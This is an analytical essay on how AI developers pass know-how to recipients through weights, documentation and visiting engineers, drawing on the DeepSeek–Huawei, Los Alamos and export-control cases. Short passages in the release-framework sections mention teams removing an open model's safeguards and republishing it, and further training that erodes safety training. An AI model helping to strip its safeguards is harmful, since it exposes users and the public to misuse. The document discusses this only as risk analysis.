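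Individual users can find it confusing to run a model without the developer's help. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions up to January 2025 on a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Users built working systems from other people's tools, but the steep learning curve discouraged some people from trying. The study recommends that developers make new models work with the common tools on the day of release, so that volunteers can spend less time on repairs.

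### What kind of knowledge was missing?

Most of what outsiders lacked in these cases was knowledge that someone could have told them but had not, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Moonshot's engineers knew that their service renamed old labels and blocked unavailable tools, and they could explain both in a few sentences once somebody asked. They may not have thought to mention them earlier because the service did both automatically.

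The missing marker is different, because nobody seems to have known about it beforehand. Moonshot's template worked in its own service, and vLLM's rule about undeclared settings was deliberate. The fault arose only when the two were combined. Even a generous developer could not have listed it in a manual without first trying the model on vLLM, as early access for hosts now allows. Von Hippel's visiting engineers had the same difficulty with faulty factory machines.

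Some of the contributor's own skill may have been tacit. He had to suspect the template and think of a way to test it. He later wrote down his methods, such as inspecting the exact tokens sent to the model when nothing else explains a fault. A reader can follow that advice, but will probably need practice to know when to use it.

Once Moonshot had corrected the template, anyone who downloaded the new version benefited without having to understand the fault or know it had existed. By contrast, recipients have to understand much of what a visiting engineer teaches before they can use it. In the earlier calculation comparing a manual with visits, each customer's cost of learning, r, is close to zero for a fix like Moonshot's, so writing one can be worthwhile even for only a few customers. However, people who keep an old copy don't benefit, and each new model can bring a new format and new faults.

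### Adapting and training models

Developers and others also publish guides to changing a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* guides include one on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. A hospital can get working code from such a guide, but not a judgement of whether its records are suitable for training or whether the adapted model is safe for its patients. The model's developer may be no better able to judge, because the answers depend on the hospital's work.

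Training a large model from scratch is harder to learn from documents than hosting one, partly because practice takes so much computing. Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 processors, or 240 processor-hours. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, which would keep a thousand of them busy for nearly three months. Even allowing for the different types of processor, the training run used thousands of times as much computing as the checks. A host can change a setting, test it and try again the next day, but nobody can afford to learn large-scale training entirely by trial and error at full size.

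Developers have published some of this experience. In 2022 Meta released the logbook for its OPT-175B model, in which engineers recorded hardware failures, restarts and the changes they made when training became unstable. A new team can learn from such a log what to expect. It is less useful for deciding how to handle a slightly different problem, because it covers one team's choices on one set of machines and usually not what would have happened if the team had chosen differently.

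Developers can put some of their engineers' know-how into software. Z.ai has published slime, the system it uses for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers and learns from how good they are. One program generates the answers and another updates the weights. If the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, the model learns from the wrong numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai says it keeps this difference to around one part in ten million for GLM-5.3. Another team can use the code without repeating all the work behind it, but still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

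## What have engineers added when they were sent to AI projects?

Published weights and guides help least with training a large model, so a supplier's engineers might matter most there. Two reported cases involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek seem to test this. In one, staff from the American chipmaker Nvidia helped DeepSeek, and its training went unusually well. In the other, engineers from the Chinese company Huawei worked at DeepSeek's premises, and the training failed. In both cases the engineers worked for the chipmaker, so their know-how was mainly about getting its chips to work well.

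### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The claim about Nvidia comes from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). In January 2026 he wrote to the US Commerce Secretary about documents that Nvidia had given the committee. According to his letter, Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal Nvidia report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia made the H800 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and a thousand of them would take nearly four months to do that training. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

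The documents concern 2024, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*. The headline summarises Nvidia's reply to Moolenaar's warning that the Chinese military now uses DeepSeek's models. In that reply, Nvidia did not address how much its staff had helped with training. Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian customer at the time, and that Nvidia had given it what he called standard technical support.

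The quotations are poor evidence that Nvidia caused the gains. DeepSeek had used almost the same words in the public report it released with V3 in December 2024, where it described the co-design as its own work. The Nvidia employee who wrote the internal report may have been quoting DeepSeek. Moolenaar may have seen other documents that describe the help in detail, but he doesn't explain in his letter what Nvidia's staff did, how many of them there were or whether they ever visited DeepSeek. He was also arguing for stricter limits on chip sales to China, and his case was stronger if Nvidia's help had mattered.

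Even if Nvidia's help was substantial, it would be hard to tell how much of the result was due to DeepSeek's own skill, because nobody trained V3 without the help. Moolenaar's argument suggests that DeepSeek contributed a good deal. He wrote that V3 needed less computing than American developers typically use for such models. Many of those developers also buy Nvidia's chips and can ask its engineers for support, so standard support is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek needed less. DeepSeek would also have needed to understand its own training system well to use a chipmaker's advice, which is Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity.

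Some knowledge also passed from DeepSeek to Nvidia. According to the letter, Nvidia's records describe using DeepSeek's R1 model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to businesses in a ready-to-run package, so it had commercial reasons to help DeepSeek whether or not DeepSeek needed the help.

### Huawei's engineers on site

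The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out (summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascend for inference, which is less demanding. The problems delayed the model, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

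The Huawei engineers may have given good advice but been limited by the chips. Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips and software. The first two are largely hardware problems. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, also had no built-in support for FP8, an eight-bit number format that DeepSeek used in training. Engineers can help a customer work around a missing format, but they can't add built-in support to a finished chip.

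Another possibility is that nobody yet had the know-how. Huawei's engineers understood the chips and DeepSeek's understood the model, but the job required knowing how the two behaved together. Huawei had announced in May 2025 that it had trained its own 718-billion-weight model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. If this is true, the chips could support a large training run, at least with a model Huawei had designed to suit them.

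Later events give some support to both explanations. In early 2026 DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, several weeks with its V4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* reports that Huawei's engineers later said working closely with DeepSeek had significantly improved how V4 ran on their chips. This is the chip supplier's own assessment, and it concerns inference, which DeepSeek could already do on Ascend chips.

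It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official had earlier said that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both statements could be true, since Huawei claimed only part of the training of one version.

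The best evidence that know-how was a limit comes from a group that took the finished V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and trained it further on Ascend 910C chips. Huawei was a member of the group, along with three research institutions in Shenzhen, and the work used at least 1,000 chips, according to the Shenzhen government's account in Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The group measured how much of the chips' capacity it was using:

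utilisation = useful calculations per second / the most the chips could do per second

*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a publicly available training recipe reached 11.67%. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently among the chips, coordinating the chips better with the ordinary processors beside them and rewriting kernels. The same job would take about a third of the time on the same chips. The same chip can therefore perform very differently depending on what its users know.

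Some of the improvement came from AuraKernel, an AI agent the team built to tune kernels. It made one common operation nearly 12 times as fast, but the most time-consuming kernels became only 9% to 24% faster. The team still had to design the agent and give it a way to check its work, but it could then do some of the tuning that a specialist would otherwise have done by hand.

However, training a finished model further is much easier than training one from scratch. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, while the Shenzhen team's final stage of training used about 10,000 examples. A fault that stops a cluster once a week might hardly affect further training but could ruin a run from scratch. The Shenzhen result therefore does not show that the 910C is stable enough for the kind of run that reportedly failed in 2025.

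Software can partly make up for slow connections between chips, one of the weaknesses the Financial Times's sources mentioned. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many specialised parts, called experts, that may be on different chips. A chip can calculate while it waits for data from the others, so the transfers cost no extra time as long as:

C / B ≤ calculations needed / bytes transferred

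Here C is the number of calculations a chip can do per second and B is the number of bytes it can exchange per second. For V4-Pro the right-hand side is 6,144, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A chip that can do 600 trillion calculations a second would therefore need to exchange about 100 billion bytes a second, and faster connections would bring little benefit. DeepSeek wrote software to overlap calculation with data exchange and tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. For ordinary inference it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not combine the steps. By 2026 DeepSeek was teaching its suppliers as well as learning from them, and in the report it advises chipmakers on how to design future chips.

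On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that neither company alone could have made the chips useful for DeepSeek's models. They say Huawei supplies the chips and basic software, while DeepSeek supplies the models and the engineering needed to run them. This fits Sims's view that people with different training often produce tacit knowledge by working together. If he is right, the Huawei engineers who went to DeepSeek in 2025 could not have passed on the missing know-how, because the two companies had not yet developed it. Other companies can copy the code of the released tools, so at least some of what Huawei and DeepSeek developed is now explicit.

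DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the run will use a newer chip, the Ascend 950. If the run succeeds, better chips and two more years of experience will both have contributed. Training a large model from scratch on the old chips with the new software would be a fairer test of what was missing in 2025, but DeepSeek has little reason to pay for that.

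Based on the evidence, I think both were limits, and the know-how was easier to improve than the 2025 reports suggested.

 The comparison with Nvidia says little about whose engineers were better, because Nvidia's staff were supporting mature chips that DeepSeek already knew well.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to share the model. By August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI had not published o3's weights, so the laboratory could not simply have downloaded them.

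Venado, a machine built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft on the installation. It also promised, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), that researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories planned to use the model and advise on safety. They would contribute judgement about risks, which is different from knowing how to keep the model running.

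When they announced the project, OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say who installed the model, who maintains it or how the laboratory gets updates. Nor did they say what OpenAI delivered besides the model, such as serving software, tests or manuals. These details would help show what the engineers added. A developer can't monitor for faults remotely on a network cut off from the internet, so either staff with clearances have to go to the machine or the laboratory's own staff have to describe a problem without revealing anything secret. Hosts of open-weight models can post an error message publicly and wait for someone to recognise it, but a classified laboratory often can't.

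Los Alamos is also an unusually capable recipient. Its staff have run supercomputers for decades, and the lab had already worked with OpenAI to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. Even if its staff needed little help, a hospital or a small government department might need a lot.

### Engineers who work with customers

Ordinary businesses can also get help from the developer's engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of them forward deployed engineers, a title that the software company Palantir made popular. Their job advertisements describe engineers who work closely with a large customer, build a system around the model and stay until people use it in their daily work. The engineers are then expected to tell colleagues at the developer what customers need and where the model falls short. The French developer Mistral offers similar help to customers, including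 those that run its models on their own machines.

Much of this work consists of fitting the model to the customer's business and has little to do with secrets about the model. An insurance company that wants help processing claims has to decide which steps to hand over, connect the model to its records and collect examples of good decisions to test it against. The engineer may know how to build such a test, but has to learn from the company's staff which claims are difficult before being of much use. The engineers in von Hippel's study kept driving back to the factory for a similar reason. A developer that hears about the same difficulty from 20 customers can build a solution into its product, so later customers may not need a visit.

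The developers' success stories are weak evidence of how much the engineers add. Developers choose which stories to publish, and the customers that get engineers tend to be large companies that have already decided to spend a lot on AI. A better test would be to give similar customers the same model and documents, send engineers to only some of them, and measure how well each system works a year after the engineers leave. The delay matters because an engineer who builds the system alone may leave a useful product that nobody at the company can repair.

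Governments have begun to send people too. In February 2026 the American government announced a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers with technical skills to countries adopting American AI. It is part of a wider effort to export American chips, models and software together. The volunteers would work for a government agency rather than the supplier, so they may know less about a particular model than its developer's engineers. They could still be just as useful, since Soviet instructors in China taught a good deal of general mathematics and statistics, and the plants whose staff they trained kept benefiting for decades. If there are more requests than volunteers, the agency could choose among equally suitable places by lot, which would give researchers a natural experiment.

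### Licensing a model and hiring its makers

A company that doesn't want to depend on another company's engineers can hire them. In March 2024 Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to the models of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, and hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for the licence. That August, Google took a similar licence from Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and hired its two founders and about 30 of its roughly 130 staff. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

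These deals look like a simple way to get know-how along with a technology. In Arora's model, a buyer has to design its payments so that the supplier will teach it properly, but a buyer that employs the teachers can ask them to teach. Microsoft also hired most of a team instead of a few of its best people, which makes sense if the team held some of its knowledge collectively.

The buyers are less likely to have needed help with the models they had licensed. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, and Google had its own. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, became a leader of Google's work on Gemini after he returned. The buyers seem to have wanted people who could build future models. Such people bring know-how about training, some of it probably tacit, as well as talent and labour, and the price does not show how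 much the buyers paid for each.

The rival explanation is that the companies wanted to avoid merger review. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the government before a large purchase of another business and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the government decides whether to challenge the purchase in court. Hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence does not normally require notice. The licence fee also gave Inflection a way to pay its investors, who would have expected to be paid if Microsoft had bought the company.

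Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to enough of a business. It then allowed the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal was in effect a merger, but dropped the matter after the national governments that had asked it to investigate withdrew their requests. Both regulators were judging what the deal did, so their conclusions do not establish why Microsoft arranged it that way.

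The companies may have chosen a licence and job offers over an ordinary purchase to avoid review, but that doesn't explain why they wanted the staff, since buying the whole company would normally have brought them too. For the same reason, hiring staff alongside a licence is not evidence that the licensed model was unusable without them. Testing that would require knowing whether Microsoft and Google ever used the licensed models, and whether another licensee managed to use them without hiring anybody.

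## Should engineering support count when a model's release is judged?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually asks what people could do with them. If its engineers will also help users, it could ask what people could do with both the weights and the help. Export control law, which governs what goods and knowledge may leave a country, has dealt with a similar question for decades and has generally treated help from people as a transfer in its own right.

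In the mid-1970s the US Defense Department asked a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, which technology it most needed to keep from communist countries. The task force's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (Defense Science Board, 1976), ranked 17 ways companies pass on technology. Four groups from government and industry each graded all 17 methods for its own field (airframes, jet engines, instruments or semiconductors).

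| Effectiveness | Ways of passing on technology, in descending order |
|---|---|
| High | Complete factories ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology areas |
| Fairly high | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Moderate | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
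| Low | Licences without know-how; products without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The highest-ranked methods usually involve long contact between the supplier's people and the recipient's. The recipient asks for specific information, applies it, learns from it and returns with new questions, often for several years. But personal contact does not always rank above documents. Engineering documents come just above consulting, and licences appear at three levels depending on how much know-how or teaching comes with them.

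The task force admitted that its ranking was "obviously arbitrary". The grades were opinions, and many of the graders worked for companies that stood to gain from the task force's advice to free most product sales from control. The task force also thought that active help works well only if the recipient has a clear goal, competent staff and an industry that can supply parts. Cohen and Levinthal later called a similar idea absorptive capacity.

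Its other reason for concentrating on know-how was that a supplier can't take it back. Congress wrote the task force's main categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979. One of them was products that come with sophisticated know-how for operating or maintaining them.

### What the law counts as help

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. The arrangement defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This information can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. The definition therefore covers any necessary knowledge that an engineer explains, whether or not it is tacit.

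The United States has a separate system for nuclear help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and their parts, while the Department of Energy authorises assistance from American people and companies under 10 CFR Part 810. An engineer can therefore need permission to advise on a foreign reactor even if no equipment leaves the country. The regulation permits many kinds of help to listed countries in advance, and other help needs specific approval.

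Westinghouse sued in 2022, arguing that South Korea's reactor exports needed American permission under Part 810. A judge dismissed the case in 2023 because a private company cannot enforce the regulation, so the court never decided whether Westinghouse was right.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines technical assistance to include help with repairs, development, manufacture, testing and maintenance, even by telephone, but it requires authorisation in far fewer cases. A supplier needs authorisation if the help concerns an item on the EU's control list and the authorities have told the supplier that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A supplier that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation.

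All three systems exempt information that is already public. The Wassenaar and EU rules also exempt the minimum help a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair an item approved for export. If governments applied the same exceptions to AI models, they would exempt much of the help hosts need, such as the correct format for a tool call.

American arms law is stricter. The Arms Export Control Act requires government approval to export military services as well as weapons, as *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains. Under the act's regulations, training foreign staff to use a weapon can require approval even if everything the instructor teaches is public. Controlling the service itself makes sense if a good teacher adds something readers could not get from the published facts.

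### American rules on weights and training

The United States also briefly had an export control designed for model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes most American export rules for commercial technology, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule mainly concerned chips but also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It covered some weights produced abroad using American technology as well.

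The rule did not cover open-weight models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also left out closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open ones. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also have exported closed weights under an exception, though not to countries under an American arms embargo.

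Companies never had to comply, because in May 2025, two days before most requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted a year later in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The department rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rescission removed both the control on weights and the provision on weights produced abroad.

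American export rules generally exempt published technology and software, so by the end of 2026 they did not cover published weights. Unpublished weights were no longer subject to a specific control, but general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and weapons-related uses could still apply to them.

The same general restrictions can cover help. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign customer can count as an export. American citizens, residents and companies also need a licence to support certain weapons and military-intelligence work abroad, even if they send nothing. In a May 2025 policy statement on training AI models, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the Bureau warned that this restriction can apply to Americans who help train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if they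 know the model is for such work. Ordinary help with running a commercial model is very different from this kind of support.

The November rule instead concentrates on computing. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The government calculates this measure for each chip as:

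total processing performance = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, giving it a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for the restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A developer that used a large Malaysian data centre to train a model for a Chinese company could therefore need a licence. It might not need a licence if it only explained by telephone how to train the model on chips the company already had, unless the information was export-controlled or the work was for weapons or military intelligence.

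The Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether Congress has given the Bureau the authority to change that position. A general control on engineering support would raise a similar question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate certain high-risk activities by Americans, but these probably do not include helping a foreign bank install a chatbot.

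### Do release frameworks consider support?

Developers and researchers have also proposed ways to decide whether publishing a model's weights is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for this decision. It proposed that developers release models more openly only as they show that the risks are manageable. It also noted that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages open-weight developers to document their models clearly and tell users about risks, since they can't easily monitor a model after release.

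A more detailed proposal comes from Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide possible users into four groups:

- ordinary users who rely on existing tools;
- skilled developers with one powerful machine;
- professional teams that can retrain and modify models;
- well-resourced actors with skills and computing comparable to the developer's.

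They advise developers to weigh what a model can do, who might use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm.

In the framework, Tse and colleagues treat misuse of the largest open models as mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing and expertise. They do not ask whether the developer's engineers might supply some of that expertise. They recommend testing a model again after a material change, such as new training data, new tools or a different way of releasing it, but do not list an offer of engineering support as such a change.

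There is a reasonable case for not counting engineering support. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous things a well-resourced actor could make it do through further training. OpenAI tried this in 2025, when its staff trained versions of gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse before releasing the weights. An attacker could hardly have more expert help than that. If a model is safe even after its developer's engineers have trained it for misuse, support for recipients should not make it much more dangerous.

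But this kind of test measures how dangerous a model could become, not how many people could make it that dangerous. If support gives an ordinary company the abilities of a professional team, more recipients can reach the worst case. The test is also less useful for deciding whether to sell a closed model to one customer, because the developer can find out what that customer can already do.

### One model in four packages

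Suppose a developer can hand over a large new language model in four ways. It can provide only the weights and the settings needed to load them. It can add documentation and reference code, then also answer questions remotely, or even send resident engineers for a year. The recipient might be a novice company with no AI engineers, a competent operator that already hosts other models, or a rival developer that trains its own.

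Nobody has compared these packages in an experiment, so the table relies on inferences from the evidence about hosts, factories and laboratories. Each row describes what that step probably adds to the one before.

| Package | Novice | Competent operator | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Very little until somebody else hosts or packages the model | A working copy, perhaps with hidden faults | Most of the model's abilities and a base for further training |
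| Documentation and reference code | A way to start, but little ability to spot mistakes | Probably the largest gain, from correct settings, formats and tests | A small gain from serving instructions, but possibly a large one from a detailed account of training |
| Remote support | Faster repairs, if the novice can describe the fault | Answers the documents missed, mostly in the first weeks | Little about serving, but possibly a lot if the engineers discuss training |
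| Resident engineers | Probably the largest gain, though it may disappear when they leave | A modest gain on common hardware, and more on unusual hardware or private software | Possibly judgement about training that is hard to write down |

The evidence is strongest for the competent operator's column. Corrected files and software fixed most of Kimi K2's failures, but only Moonshot's engineers could tell outsiders about the Enforcer.

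A novice gains less from documents because, like the beginners in the biology trial, it often can't tell when it has made a mistake. Resident engineers can avoid this problem by doing the work themselves, but the novice keeps the benefit only if they also teach, as the Soviet instructors did in China.

The novice may not need any of this, because it can rent the model from a competent operator. When a developer helps one host, all of that host's customers get a better model. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about misuse: one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can run.

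The estimates for the rival are the least certain, because the engineers in the DeepSeek cases worked for chipmakers rather than a competing developer. A rival probably has little to learn about running a model, and the value of contact with the developer would depend on whether the rival could ask why it made particular training choices. The rival might learn less from a long visit spent only on installation than from a frank technical report.

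### Support can also make a model safer

The case for counting support is strongest when a developer has judged a model safe to hand over because few recipients could use it dangerously. If the developer then teaches a recipient to retrain it, that judgement may no longer hold. The recipient also keeps those skills for its next model, which might come from another supplier.

However, engineers can pass on safeguards along with capability. Tse and colleagues describe filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anyone who has the weights can switch these filters off, but they still prevent accidents and give honest customers a starting point. Further training can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless, and customers may not install corrections the developer publishes. A visiting engineer can set up the filters, retest the model after further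 training and explain why an update matters. A hospital with this help would probably be safer than one with the same weights and no help.

Support also lets the developer see some of what happens after the handover. A developer that publishes weights usually can't see who uses them or for what, whereas an engineer working with a customer may notice that a project has changed. It is unclear how much protection this gives, because the customer can hide its plans and the engineer's employer wants to keep the contract.

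A badly designed rule could therefore make things worse. If offering support made a release harder to approve, a developer might publish the weights without support. Careless recipients would then have the same model with fewer safeguards, and determined ones would still have the weights. Controls on conversations are also hard to enforce. In 1976 Bucy's task force worried that American consultants might not realise that export law covered their advice, and that the government might not know they were giving it.

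Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give governments more independence than access through a supplier's service, because the supplier can't withdraw the weights. That is true of the file, but a government that relies on the supplier's engineers to run the model is still partly dependent, because the supplier can end visits, stop answering questions and stop providing updates.

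A supplier cannot withdraw what the recipient's staff have learned. It keeps its influence when its engineers do the work themselves, because the system may deteriorate without them. Teaching the staff gradually gives that influence away, and the recipient can keep the skills for decades. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw support later therefore has a reason to teach less, while a customer should want more teaching.

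### Would controls on support make a difference?

One objection is that such controls achieve little, because fixes soon become public and skilled recipients can solve problems alone. The objection is mostly right about running open-weight models. Banning Moonshot from talking to the vLLM contributor might have delayed the repairs to Kimi K2, but he was already finding faults himself, and most export rules would have exempted the published fix anyway.

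The objection is weaker when no public community can find and share the answers. If a customer runs a closed model on a private network with the developer's own serving software, nobody outside can publish a correction. The objection is also weaker for large-scale training, where trial and error is very expensive.

Chipmaking provides some evidence about what happens when a skilled recipient loses its visiting engineers. In October 2022 the United States began requiring Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Two American equipment makers, KLA and Lam Research, withdrew staff from the memory-chip company YMTC. YMTC still produced 232-layer memory chips, among the most advanced in the world, and the next year they appeared in a drive that anyone could buy. But YMTC had announced the technology before the engineers left, already had a lot of foreign equipment,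 and soon faced restrictions on buying more. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much the engineers had contributed or how much faster YMTC might have expanded with them.

Bucy's task force offered a better standard than whether a control stops the recipient altogether. It thought the government should compare what a country would gain from a transfer now with what it would eventually achieve by itself. For engineering support, the time a control buys is roughly:

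time gained = time the recipient needs alone − time it needs with help

If a host could find a fault in six weeks and the developer could explain it in a day, preventing the conversation would gain about six weeks at most, and less if somebody else published the answer. Six weeks would matter little to a steel plant, but Moonshot replaced Kimi K2 several times in little more than a year, so it might be a noticeable part of a model's useful life. If engineers could save a rival two years of failed training runs, withholding them would matter far more. (Both periods are invented.)

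This standard suggests treating public releases and private agreements differently. A developer that publishes weights should assume that competent operators will learn to run them well even without its help, so refusing to answer their questions is a weak safeguard. Before sending engineers to a customer, it should ask what they will teach, what the customer can already do and whether the safeguards will remain after the engineers leave. If it agrees to send engineers after releasing a model, it has reason to repeat the parts of its risk assessment that assumed the recipient lacked skill.
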